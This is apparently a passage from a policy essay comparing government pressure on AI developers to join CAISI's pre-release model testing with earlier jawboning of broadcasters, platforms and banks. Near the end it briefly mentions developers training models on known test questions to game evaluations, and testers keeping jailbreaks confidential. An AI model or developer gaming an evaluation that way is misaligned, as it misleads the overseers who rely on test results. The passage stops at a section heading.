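Two other federal contract clauses, as described, would not make a developer join CAISI's pre-release testing. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" provision governs what the military may do with a model. GSA released a draft clause on the day of the CAISI agreement. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Federal AI Procurement Tightens* reports that the clause would add a 72-hour reporting requirement and a provision on "American AI systems", but Tech Jacks Solutions had not confirmed its source.

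The Pentagon makes testing a condition of using a model. Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations on each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with baselines and human answers, without supervision from Anthropic. But these tests cover a product the Pentagon plans to use, and a developer could pass them without signing an agreement with CAISI.

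There is no public evidence that an agency has dropped a supplier for refusing pre-release testing, but all five major developers have signed up for the testing, so no agency has had occasion to do so.

Even without a formal rule, procurement could put pressure on a developer that declines testing. If agencies came to rely on CAISI's results, that developer might lose sales to a competitor whose model had been tested. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes a Pentagon agreement with eight AI vendors for classified systems, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without any one of them.

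### A buyer's demand or a penalty

The Pentagon's tests of new Claude versions are a legitimate demand from a buyer. A military user needs to know how a model behaves in the tasks it will perform, and a developer that dislikes the tests can decline the business and sell to someone else. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic is a penalty aimed at conduct outside the contract. Under the ban, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails, even though this would not have affected the army's boots or software.

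A requirement to join CAISI's programme could be a reasonable purchasing condition or a penalty. Requiring pre-release access to the model an agency is buying could be reasonable if the agency needed the model on launch day. Refusing to buy a developer's document-summarising tool because the developer had withheld an unrelated model from CAISI would be much closer to a penalty, since the agency would learn nothing about the tool from tests of the other model.

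The September ruling may nevertheless make it easier to exclude a developer that refuses testing. The majority accepted uncertainty about Claude's performance as part of the case for a security risk, and a refusal to test also leaves officials uncertain. The Pentagon could write testing into its contracts and argue, as it did successfully with "all lawful uses", that it excluded the company for rejecting an essential term. It would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, which would be difficult if it could test the model itself before using it.

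## Earlier cases: broadcasters and online platforms

American officials put informal pressure on companies long before there were AI models to test, and some of the best-documented cases come from broadcasting. A television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to operate and must renew it periodically. The FCC must also approve any merger that would transfer the licence. It judges both renewals and mergers by whether they serve the "public interest", a standard broad enough to cover almost anything a station broadcasts. Sperry (2026), in *Censorship-by-Proxy*, points out that most other media companies face no such reviews.

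If an FCC chairman complains in a speech about violence on television, a station owner whose license is up for renewal has good reason to show less of it, even though no rule has changed. Lawyers call this "regulation by raised eyebrow".

### The family viewing hour

In June 1974, a House committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. The committee had raised the subject five years running and now hinted at "punitive action". The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, was therefore under pressure himself when he began to press the networks. Ferguson (1976), the trial judge in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, gives the fullest account of Wiley's campaign, drawing on weeks of testimony and the networks' internal memos.

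Wiley's staff proposed formal inquiries, new rules and policy statements. Wiley thought such steps would raise serious First Amendment problems and might breach a law that forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, so he decided to talk to the networks instead. But he let the staff keep drafting. The trade press, which network executives read closely, reported on the drafts, and this made the threat of a rule more believable.

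On 10 October, Wiley told broadcasters in Illinois that if self-regulation failed, "governmental action to protect the public may be required". On 7 November, he asked the Washington vice presidents of ABC, CBS and NBC to put warnings on unsuitable programmes and show them later in the evening, suggesting 9 p.m. as a starting point for discussion. Two weeks later, in a two-hour meeting with the networks' presidents, he said the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to stations' licence renewal forms. NBC's vice chairman, David Adams, described these remarks in a memo as "not very veiled threats". Wiley dropped the idea when the executives objected.

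The threat worked on NBC because Adams wanted to avoid the "time and trouble" of containing the FCC, though he thought the networks could do it in the long run. On 27 November, he wrote that NBC would do better to agree on a common approach with the other networks than to risk "driving the matter to regulatory action". NBC already opened its evenings with family programmes, so by agreeing it would give up only the freedom to stop. Since c was barely above b, a small expected loss was enough to satisfy the participation inequality.

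CBS had a different reason to go along. Its president, Arthur Taylor, was worried about violence on television, but when CBS had earlier improved its children's programmes, children switched to stations showing what it had dropped. He would commit CBS publicly only if its competitors had to do the same. Ferguson found that Taylor could not have persuaded the rest of the industry without Wiley's pressure. The threat that pushed NBC and ABC therefore also protected CBS from losing viewers to them.

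But Taylor did not want CBS to look obedient. On 18 December, the New York Times reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Taylor telephoned Wiley that day and berated him. The first known draft of CBS's proposal to be addressed to the industry's code board instead of Wiley is dated the same day. Wiley then called NBC's president and said that he had not meant to threaten anyone with hearings, but that the FCC would open an inquiry if it could not reach an agreement with the networks.

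The code belonged to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade association. On 8 April 1975, the NAB amended it to keep programmes unsuitable for a general family audience out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. The FCC had already told Congress that the new guidelines were "a major accomplishment for industry self-regulation".

### The 1976 ruling and the 1979 appeal

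The programmes' writers and producers had no part in these negotiations, and Wiley had refused to let a citizens' group observe them. The Writers Guild, other Hollywood unions and several producers sued the FCC, the networks and the NAB. Tandem Productions, which made the comedy *All in the Family*, also sued them.

At trial, Wiley denied threatening anyone. Taylor testified that nobody had worried about the FCC, because it had no power over programme content. Ferguson gave more weight to what the executives had written at the time. Richard Jencks, a CBS vice president, had put quotation marks around "voluntary" when describing what Wiley wanted. When Taylor explained the plan to the chairman of CBS, he cited Congress's and Wiley's interest in televised violence, not his own concern. Ferguson concluded that the threat of regulation was a "crucial, necessary, and indispensable cause" of the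 policy.

He ruled that the FCC could make suggestions but could not back them with threats, however vague. If it made a suggestion without clearly denying any intention to regulate, broadcasters could reasonably take it as a threat. The FCC had also broken the law on how agencies make policy by negotiating a new policy in private, without giving the public notice or a chance to comment.

Ferguson also held that the networks and the NAB had violated the First Amendment by enforcing the government's wishes instead of using their own judgement. Tandem could seek damages from them but not from the government, which had sovereign immunity. Ferguson let broadcasters keep the family hour if they independently thought it was good policy.

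All the parties appealed, and in 1979 an appeals court set the judgment aside without deciding whether Wiley had coerced anyone. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc*, Sneed (1979) held for the court that the FCC should consider the complaints against it first, because Congress had made it the expert on broadcasting, and that courts could review its decision afterwards. Sneed accepted that Wiley's activities were "beyond dispute" but was less certain than Ferguson that they had caused the policy.

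Sneed argued that the FCC might be more open in its own proceeding than as a defendant. This was generous to the agency, since Ferguson found that its commissioners had approved Wiley's campaign in advance. But Sneed was right that people tend to judge jawboning by its results. He observed that they often praise it as leadership when they like the outcome and call it unprincipled when they don't.

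The case therefore produced no binding ruling on coercion, but its record shows in unusual detail how a regulator can get an industry to adopt a policy that he doubts he could lawfully impose.

### The suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's programme

Fifty years later, another FCC chairman was much less discreet. On 15 September 2025, Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, made remarks about the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

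Carr aimed his remarks largely at local stations, which hold FCC licences and can decline to show a network's programmes. He suggested they tell ABC's owner, Disney, that they would not run Kimmel's show because they faced "the possibility of fines or license revocation". Within hours, Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many stations affiliated with ABC, said they would stop showing it. ABC then suspended the programme. Nexstar also needed the FCC's approval for its planned purchase of another station owner, Tegna.

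Carr later denied responsibility and pointed out that all the companies said they had made their own business decisions. Such statements are weak evidence when they come from companies he regulates. Sperry cites a Rolling Stone report in which two sources said several executives thought Kimmel had not crossed the line but feared retaliation. The timing also points to pressure. But some viewers were angry with Kimmel before Carr spoke, so the stations may also have had commercial reasons.

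Carr probably could not have carried out much of his threat. The law professor Volokh (2025) told a Senate committee that the FCC might be able to impose a modest fine under its rule against distorting the news. He saw no justification for demanding a suspension over one false statement, and no precedent in the past four decades for more than a token punishment. But a station owner has to consider the cost of an investigation as well as its likely result, as Adams did at NBC.

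ABC put the show back on the air the following week, and Nexstar and Sinclair resumed it a few days later. Many viewers and performers had protested the suspension, which made giving in more damaging than it had first seemed. The pressure continued in April 2026, when President Trump and Melania Trump called on ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about her.

Sperry thinks Carr's conduct closely resembles that of the Rhode Island book commission in *Bantam Books*. But he doubts Kimmel could get a court to rule on it, because Kimmel would first have to show that the companies took him off the air because of Carr and not by their own judgement.

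### A sheriff's letters to card companies

Online businesses do not need broadcast licences, but they depend on other companies that officials can pressure. In 2015, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the sex-related advertisements on Backpage.com, a classified-advertising website. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, urging them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy advertisements there. Both companies then barred the use of their cards on the site.

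Backpage sued Dart, and a federal appeals court ruled for the site at an early stage of the case. Dart had made no explicit threat, so the judges examined how he had written the letter. He had signed it as sheriff, suggested that the companies might be prosecuted, and asked each to name, within a week, someone he could "work with". The court quoted that phrase and explained in brackets that it meant "harass, pester".

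Volokh recounts that, before the letter was sent, one of Dart's staff wrote a memo proposing to send the companies "reminders" that they might be liable for suspicious payments and might face money-laundering prosecutions or "hefty fines". The memo gave the court even clearer evidence that the letter was meant to frighten the companies.

An official with less power can lawfully send a similar letter. In 1980, a New York City welfare administrator urged department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on public assistance. A court found that the letter was a sincere appeal. Volokh notes that the administrator had no enforcement power over the stores, and wonders how the case would have looked if a sheriff had written the letter.

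### Murthy v. Missouri

The Biden administration's dealings with social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic produced much more evidence than Dart's letter, but the people who sued still lost. In July 2021, President Biden accused platforms of "killing people" by tolerating posts that might discourage vaccination. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* says that his staff also raised the possibility of making platforms liable for users' posts, while officials privately pressed them to remove content. One official told a platform that the White House was considering its "options on what to do".

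Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued. An appeals court found in 2023 that some officials had probably coerced the platforms. It relied on the urgent tone of the officials' messages, their power over the companies, and the "unspoken 'or else'" behind their requests.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision in 2024 without deciding whether anyone had been coerced. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a government defendant's actions. The Court found that they had not linked particular past restrictions to particular officials. It noted that platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content" and had often used their own judgement.

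Jill Hines had the best evidence of any plaintiff, but Facebook had been restricting her pages before most of its communications with the White House. The pressure had also largely subsided by 2022. Even if a court ordered officials to stop, the platforms could keep the policies they had adopted under pressure.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the majority had required too much. He argued that when the White House got Facebook to change a general policy, the change affected every later decision under that policy, including decisions about Hines. He has a good point, because a company that changes one rule may remove thousands of posts that no official mentioned, and the majority's approach may leave none of the affected users able to sue. But the majority was right that a platform might have removed the same posts anyway.

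Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, told a House committee in 2024 that "the government pressure was wrong" and that he regretted not speaking out more. His statement is evidence that officials applied pressure, but it doesn't show which removals resulted from that pressure.

### Apps and groups that track immigration officers

In 2025, officials made the link between government pressure and a company's decision much easier to establish by publicly claiming credit for the result. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and alerted users within five miles. Apple removed the app from its store on 2 October 2025, when it had more than 1.14 million users. Attorney General Pam Bondi said publicly that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that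 Apple had done so.

ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December. Calvert (2026) writes in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that the case will probably depend on what Bondi told Apple in private. Aaron has to show that she coerced Apple rather than merely persuaded it, and a demand is not necessarily a threat. No court had ruled on his claim when Calvert wrote in January 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has separately sued for records of officials' demands to technology companies.

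Two other plaintiffs have already won a preliminary injunction against the government. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people around Chicago shared sightings of ICE officers, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for preserving videos of ICE activity. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had probably violated the First Amendment.

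Calvert (2026) reports in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that Alonso relied largely on officials' public statements taking credit for the removals. He inferred from these that officials had demanded action rather than just requested it. One statement he quoted was Bondi's boast about ICEBlock, so some of the evidence about Eyes Up, the app in his case, came from how officials had treated a similar app. The government did not argue that the speech was unprotected by the First Amendment. Alonso has not yet made a final decision.

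Sperry predicts that, after *Murthy*, platforms may be the only ones that can bring such cases successfully. The Rosado ruling suggests that users can still succeed when officials target a particular group or app and publicly claim credit. An official who kept quiet would be much harder to sue. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Calvert quotes, suspects that Bondi and Noem celebrated in public because they wanted Trump to notice.

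### Why officials press the company in the middle

In all these cases, officials pressured a company that had less to lose by giving in than the people it dealt with. CBS could fill an evening hour with another comedy more easily than the producer of *All in the Family* could replace CBS. Apple, with its many apps, also had less at stake than Aaron, who had only one.

Because of this difference, a much weaker threat is enough. Suppose a card company earns $200,000 a year from a website that takes $50 million a year in card payments, and an official could cost either business $100 million. The official would have to raise the website's risk of that penalty by 50 percentage points to make it give up card payments for a year, but raising the card company's risk by 0.2 points would be enough to make it drop the website. The c in the participation inequality includes only the card company's loss,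 so the website's $50 million does not affect the card company's decision.

The company that officials pressure also has the evidence of that pressure, but it has little reason to use it, because complaining risks a quarrel with them. A platform's users may want to complain but be unable to prove that officials were involved. Visa knew exactly what Dart had written, while Backpage had to find out, and the Hollywood writers needed a lawsuit to see the networks' memos.

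Pressure on customers can work the same way. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites, and advertisers use its ratings to decide where to advertise. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025. Sperry reports that the commission ended the investigation in April 2026, after getting advertising agencies to agree to stop using NewsGuard's services. The commission deprived NewsGuard of those customers without having to win a case against it.

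### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

AI developers need the government's goodwill as regularly as the networks did, so they have good reason to notice signs of official disapproval. Some of the threats against them have been more explicit. Lutnick told Anthropic outright that its export restrictions might return, whereas Dart only hinted at prosecution.

Officials have also worked in private in both industries. Wiley kept a citizens' group out of his meetings, and the White House explained its review framework only to invited companies. The public cannot read that framework, whereas Wiley's campaign produced a published code, so the writers could read the policy they were challenging.

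Anthropic may have had motives similar to CBS's. A company that already spends money on behaving well gains when officials push its competitors to do the same. Anthropic may have promised to work towards a shared industry standard because it thought the standard would make AI safer, but the standard would also make rivals pay for the kind of testing Anthropic was already paying for.

The comparison is weaker on who bears the loss. A developer that gives testers early access uses its own engineers' time and risks its own secrets, so it has more reason to resist than Visa had. It would also avoid much of the difficulty in *Murthy*, because it would know what officials had asked of it and why it had agreed. But when officials ask a developer to withhold a model, the developer is again an intermediary, and its customers bear some of the loss. OpenAI's customers had to wait while the company limited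 the release of GPT-5.6. Legion LegalTech's Canadian staff lost Fable while Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, and Anthropic was free to accept terms that did not suit Legion.

The pressure also differs in purpose, because the family hour and the removal of ICEBlock reduced what people could watch or say, while a test produces information about a model. Wiley avoided a formal rule partly because he thought it might be unconstitutional. Congress could probably require developers to submit models for testing, so officials who press for access are mainly making up for the lack of a statute. Their aim is therefore easier to defend, but Ferguson's complaint that the public had no notice and no chance to comment still applies.

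Officials also have less excuse for avoiding written rules on AI than on broadcasting. Wiley said that judgements about family viewing were highly subjective, and that the lack of an objective standard was one of the best reasons to prefer self-regulation. AI testers can at least count how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes. It is harder to decide how many steps are too many, but officials have to decide that whether or not they write it down.

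A court might also be less inclined to follow Sneed and send a developer's complaint back to the agency. Sneed deferred to the FCC because Congress had put it in charge of a long-established system of regulation. CAISI has no comparable role, and no statute authorizes it to decide disputes about testing.

Some requests to AI companies are closer to the speech cases. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is one, because Anthropic and OpenAI later said they would not publish their methods. The companies may well have thought secrecy was the responsible choice. But if fear of the NSA influenced their decision, outside cryptographers would be in much the same position as the television writers in 1975. They would be missing out on the methods partly because of a private conversation, with no order to challenge.

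## Earlier cases: pressure on banks through supervision

Bank supervisors can look in a bank's files, whereas Richard Wiley had to ask television executives what their networks were planning. Federal examiners visit American banks every 12 or 18 months, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*, to check their loans, controls and treatment of customers. The examiners work for the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails.

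Bank supervision is closer to frontier AI testing than broadcasting is. Like CAISI's testers, bank examiners see things that the public can't, and they keep most of what they find confidential. They also work for agencies that can restrict a bank's business, much as CAISI belongs to the department that controls exports. The main difference is that a bank cannot decline an examination, because Congress has given the agencies the legal right to examine it.

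Keeping examiners' findings confidential helps prevent bank runs. If an examiner immediately published a finding that a tenth of a bank's property loans would probably never be repaid, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered. AI testers have a similar reason to keep a jailbreak confidential until the developer has fixed it.

### How a concern becomes an instruction

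*The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes the increasingly severe responses that the FDIC's manuals set out for a problem at a bank. In many cases an examiner only needs to make a written recommendation or use "moral suasion", which means persuading the bank to change its practices. If that fails, the agency can take informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding with the bank's board, or formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine. The FDIC generally takes informal or formal action once a bank's rating falls to 3 or worse on a scale where 5 is the worst.

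At the time of the audit, the FDIC had no formal definition of moral suasion, although its examiners used it routinely. An examiner might tell a bank's president that she is uncomfortable with the account of a payday lender, a company that makes small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. She has not ordered the bank to close the account, but her findings will affect the bank's rating, and her agency also reviews banks' applications to expand. If the account earns the bank $30,000 a year and a blocked expansion would cost it $3 million, a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of a blocked expansion is enough to make the bank close the account, and the lender may never learn why.

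Regulators can put the same pressure on other financial companies. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *NRA v. Vullo* concerned allegations that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers this way.

### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed a new way to fight consumer fraud. Dishonest merchants often take money from people's bank accounts through a payment processor, which sends the withdrawals through its own account at a bank. The lawyers thought some banks knew about the fraud or were ignoring signs of it. If those banks stopped handling the payments, the merchants could no longer collect. The department called this Operation Choke Point and issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, 20 of them to banks the FDIC supervised. By July 2015, it had filed civil suits against three banks.

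Critics in Congress believed that the operation was really meant to cut off lawful businesses that officials disliked. Much of their evidence concerned a 2011 article on payment processors in an FDIC journal, which listed 30 types of merchant associated with high-risk activities. Some were crimes, such as Ponzi schemes, but the list also included coin dealers, firearms sales and tobacco sales. The journal was not official policy, yet some bankers took the list to mean that the FDIC wanted them to avoid these customers. American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters* reports that the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded to Congress that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships, and called this an agency "failure".

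Official inquiries reached different conclusions about whether officials had intended this. According to the House Oversight Committee's staff report *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), the FDIC explicitly meant the list to influence banks, and its policymakers discussed how to make sure that bankers would "get the message". The report also accused senior officials of personal animus towards payday lending. By contrast, the Justice Department's internal watchdog examined its own department and found no misconduct and no sign that the operation had been designed around internet payday lenders, JD Supra reports.

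The OIG, whose audit appeared after both, reached a conclusion between the two. It judged that the FDIC's part in Choke Point had been "inconsequential" and found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. Payday lending was the exception. FDIC staff had used moral suasion to discourage banks from making payday loans or processing payments for payday lenders, and in two cases had done so in writing, giving the bank's reputation as their main concern. The OIG cleared five senior officials of pursuing personal agendas but said they had acted on "a widely-held understanding" that the FDIC's leaders disfavoured this business. Junior staff had also picked up on their leaders' views and in several cases handled banks in ways that did not follow the FDIC's written policy, so informal pressure had influenced the agency's own staff before it reached any bank.

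Nobody knows how many banks felt this pressure. The OIG identified only three banks where officials had raised concerns about processing payday lenders' payments. But the FDIC did not keep a central record of such communications, and the auditors reviewed a hand-picked sample of 23 of the 4,138 banks the agency supervised. They also relied partly on interviews with bankers, who may not have wanted to complain about their supervisor.

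In 2018, payday lenders suing the FDIC filed hundreds of pages of exhibits, including internal FDIC documents and part of a deposition. The filing made more of the record public, but the lenders had chosen exhibits that helped their case. The FDIC settled in 2019, before any court had decided whether it had unlawfully driven the lenders out of banking.

### Three banks that refused

The audit's clearest example of coercion, which was unrelated to Choke Point, involved three FDIC-supervised banks that offered refund anticipation loans. These are short-term loans against a customer's expected tax refund. Tax preparers arranged the loans, and the FDIC doubted that the banks could make sure thousands of preparers followed consumer protection law. In late 2009 and early 2010, it asked all three banks for plans to stop offering the loans.

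The banks refused, and in early 2011 the FDIC became aggressive. In one case, it sent hundreds of examiners on simultaneous, unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather evidence against a single bank. In another, an FDIC lawyer confronted a bank's board to pressure it to drop the loans. By April 2012, all three banks had given in.

These banks held out against their supervisor, which no major developer has yet done in American AI testing. Their experience shows what can happen when a company treats a supervisor's request as optional. The OIG concluded that the FDIC had acted within its broad legal authority, which lets it stop practices that threaten a bank's soundness or harm consumers. But the FDIC had drafted a policy on these loans in 2010 and never finished it, so the banks had no settled standard to meet or dispute.

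Supervisors have a reasonable defence of their conduct in both episodes. A payment processor can have thousands of merchants as clients, and anti-money-laundering rules generally don't apply to it, so the bank may be the only business in the payment chain with a duty to look for fraud. An informal, private warning also often does less harm to a bank than a public order. These are much better reasons for warning banks about fraud and poor controls than for discouraging them from serving a lawful type of customer that they monitor properly. The FDIC partly accepted this distinction. Starting in September 2013, it withdrew the references to types of merchant and told staff not to have banks close deposit accounts solely because of reputation risk.

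### The crypto pause letters

Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC wrote to 24 banks about their cryptocurrency activities. In April 2022 it publicly asked all the banks it supervises to report any plans for such activities, but the letters were confidential. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2025), the FDIC asked some of the banks to pause their activities, some not to expand them, and some only for information.

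One of the letters, which the FDIC (2025) later released with names blacked out, went to a bank that wanted to let customers buy and sell Bitcoin in its mobile app. The bank had first described the plan to the FDIC in May 2021, and had since answered several rounds of questions and begun testing the service. On 21 October 2022, the FDIC's regional director requested that the bank "refrain from providing this service" until the agency had finished its review, but did not say when that would be. The letter said it was confidential and that nobody could make it public "in any manner". In an earlier letter, quoted in Blockworks' *Coinbase's fray with the FDIC continues*, the FDIC acknowledged that it did not yet know which regulatory filings, if any, a bank would need, and "respectfully" asked the bank to pause everything related to crypto.

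These banks had little choice about complying with a "request." The review of the Bitcoin app was part of an examination that had started ten days before the letter, so the people asking for the pause were also assessing the bank.

The FDIC OIG (2024) criticised this process in a report completed in October 2023. It found that the FDIC had not set a timeframe for reviewing banks' submissions or responding to them, and had not finished assessing the risks of crypto. According to bankregblog's *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto*, some banks apparently never got the feedback that the letters had promised. A pause with no end date can become a ban without anyone deciding to impose one. The number of banks is redacted in the published version of the OIG's report.

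The letters became public because Coinbase, a crypto exchange, hired the research firm History Associates to request them. After the FDIC refused, History Associates sued in June 2024. The FDIC released heavily redacted letters, then a fuller set of 25, including two new ones, on 3 January 2025. On 5 February, under new leadership, it published 175 more documents and disclosed the number of banks in its cover note. In the FDIC's press release, acting chairman Travis Hill said the agency's approach had created a perception that it was "closed for business" to banks interested in blockchain.

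Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, wrote on X that the letters showed "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity", Banking Dive reported. Grewal (2025) told Congress that they were part of a wider trend of "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts for businesses that officials dislike. The Bitcoin letter supports the first claim better than the second, because in it regulators asked the bank to hold back a product, not to close any crypto company's account.

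The FDIC also had sound reasons to be careful. It insures deposits against bank failure, and customers who buy Bitcoin in their bank's app might wrongly think that insurance covers it. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt three weeks after the Bitcoin letter. These risks could easily have justified a short pause while examiners assessed them, but they didn't justify failing to reply. The FDIC could have set itself a deadline without reducing safety. It did so in February 2024, when it added timeframes for feedback and instructions for completing a review to its internal procedures.

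### The end of reputation risk

Reputation risk is the danger that bad publicity will damage a bank. Examiners could easily raise this concern because almost any unpopular customer could attract bad publicity. It was also hard for a bank to disprove.

On 7 April 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule, *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, which bars them from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk. The ban covers informal criticism as well as formal action, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), which matters because Choke Point's critics had complained mostly about conversations and letters. The agencies said that considering reputation risk had made examinations more subjective and had not helped them predict bank failures, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC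 Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) explains. In their view, examiners could address real dangers under more measurable categories, such as credit or liquidity risk. The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputation risk from its own supervision and proposed in February to write the change into its rules.

The rule would have prohibited the two written warnings about payday lenders, at least as the FDIC phrased them. It might not have changed the Bitcoin letter, because that letter cited safety, soundness and consumer protection. The FDIC also had legal and compliance objections to refund anticipation loans. An examiner who dislikes a bank's customer can usually find other grounds for objecting, though she now has to give a reason that the bank can check. The rule also restricts what examiners may object to but gives outsiders no new way to find out what examiners said.

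In August, the OCC and the FDIC went further and told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Regulators said this would turn examiners' attention away from process and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The new standards should reduce petty or arbitrary pressure, but they may also make it harder for examiners to intervene early. Examiners have traditionally used moral suasion to get a bank to fix a weakness while it is still small, and a weakness in a bank's controls may not look like a material financial risk until it has lost the bank money. Sanneh notes in a later article that the change leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing such risks.

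### Stress tests

The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests are much more open than ordinary supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires them for large banks. The Fed publishes the details of a hypothetical severe recession, uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in it, and then publishes each bank's results.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) estimated that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion in a scenario where unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The banks' combined capital would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% of their risk-adjusted assets, far above the 4.5% minimum. The results normally determine how much extra capital each bank must hold, so a bank that does badly knows what the penalty is and which test led to it.

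Banks still thought the tests were too secretive, because the Fed did not fully disclose its models. A bank could see that the Fed expected it to lose $10 billion but not work out why. In December 2024, banking groups sued for more transparency and a say in how the tests were designed. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that litigation had prompted the reforms that followed but thought them overdue, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Her reasons included results that swung from year to year and the lack of an appeals process.

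Governor Michael Barr opposed the reforms. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported his warning that banks could use full knowledge of the models to "game the results". For example, if a model predicted losses of 6% on one kind of loan and 3% on another that was equally risky, a bank could switch to the second kind and need less capital without becoming any safer. If every bank did this, they would all be exposed to the same mistake in the model. Barr also thought asking for public comment on each important change would make the models "ossify".

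In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models, which is some evidence that opening the models to comment slows updates. Barr (2026) argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the stress tests were already stagnating and that recent changes had weakened them. However, the freeze may have been a one-time delay rather than a sign that every future update will be slow.

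The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that it will seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. A bank whose capital falls by 3 percentage points in one test and 5 in the next would count as having lost 4. Bao (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the vote, writes that the averaging will start in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to cut annual swings in capital requirements by about half.

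Barr's worry about gaming applies even more to AI, because a developer that had the exact questions in a biology test could train its model on the answers. This justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the results. The Fed published each bank's results for years without fully disclosing its stress-test models. Publishing results also lets outsiders judge the test itself. They can see that capital fell less in the 2026 test than in recent years, and ask whether the banks had become stronger or the test easier.

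### Candid information and unaccountable pressure

| | Bank examinations | Stress tests | CAISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | Yes, if it is a large bank | No statute requires it |
| What is the standard? | Broad, such as "safety and soundness" | Published scenario and capital minimums | No announced pass mark |
| Who sees the results? | The bank and its supervisors | Everyone | The developer and officials, with some public summaries |
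| What can follow? | Criticism, restrictions or fines | A higher capital requirement | No penalty in the announced terms |

Bank examiners learn a great deal because the law gives them access to a bank's files and because they return to check whether the bank has fixed the problems they found. Confidentiality makes it safer for a bank to discuss its worst loans, and because examiners usually start with a recommendation, admitting a problem need not lead straight to a fine. CAISI's arrangements already have some of these features, including repeated testing and private reports of flaws, but CAISI has no legal right of access, so a developer can choose what to hand over.

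The pressure on banks came from other features, most of which did little to help examiners learn about the banks. The FDIC could have defined moral suasion, recorded when staff used it and given banks a way to contest it, all without examiners losing access to any files. It could also have published what it was asking banks to do while keeping its findings about each bank secret. Depositors would have learned almost nothing about the soundness of their own bank from an announcement that the FDIC wanted banks to delay new crypto services. But the announcement would have allowed crypto companies, Congress and the public to dispute the policy in 2022, instead of learning of it through a lawsuit more than two years later.

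The supervisor's power over the bank is harder to judge, because it encourages candour but also lets examiners apply pressure. A bank has reason to fear the examiner if it hides bad loans, but also if it keeps a customer she dislikes. Banking law at least gives the agencies this power openly, and the 2026 rule now limits one way of using it. The Commerce Department can put similar pressure on AI developers through export controls, but no comparable rule limits how it may use them to influence testing. The White House has also not published the review framework, which might tell developers what officials expect.

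## What pressure does to the independence of testing

Someone who tests an AI model may rely on its developer for access and on the government for a salary, and either could use this to get a more convenient result. How easily they could do so depends on who chooses the tests and the version of the model to test, who pays, who interprets the results, and who decides what happens next. A tester is independent to the extent that neither the developer nor the government can use these powers to change the findings.

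### Five ways to influence a result

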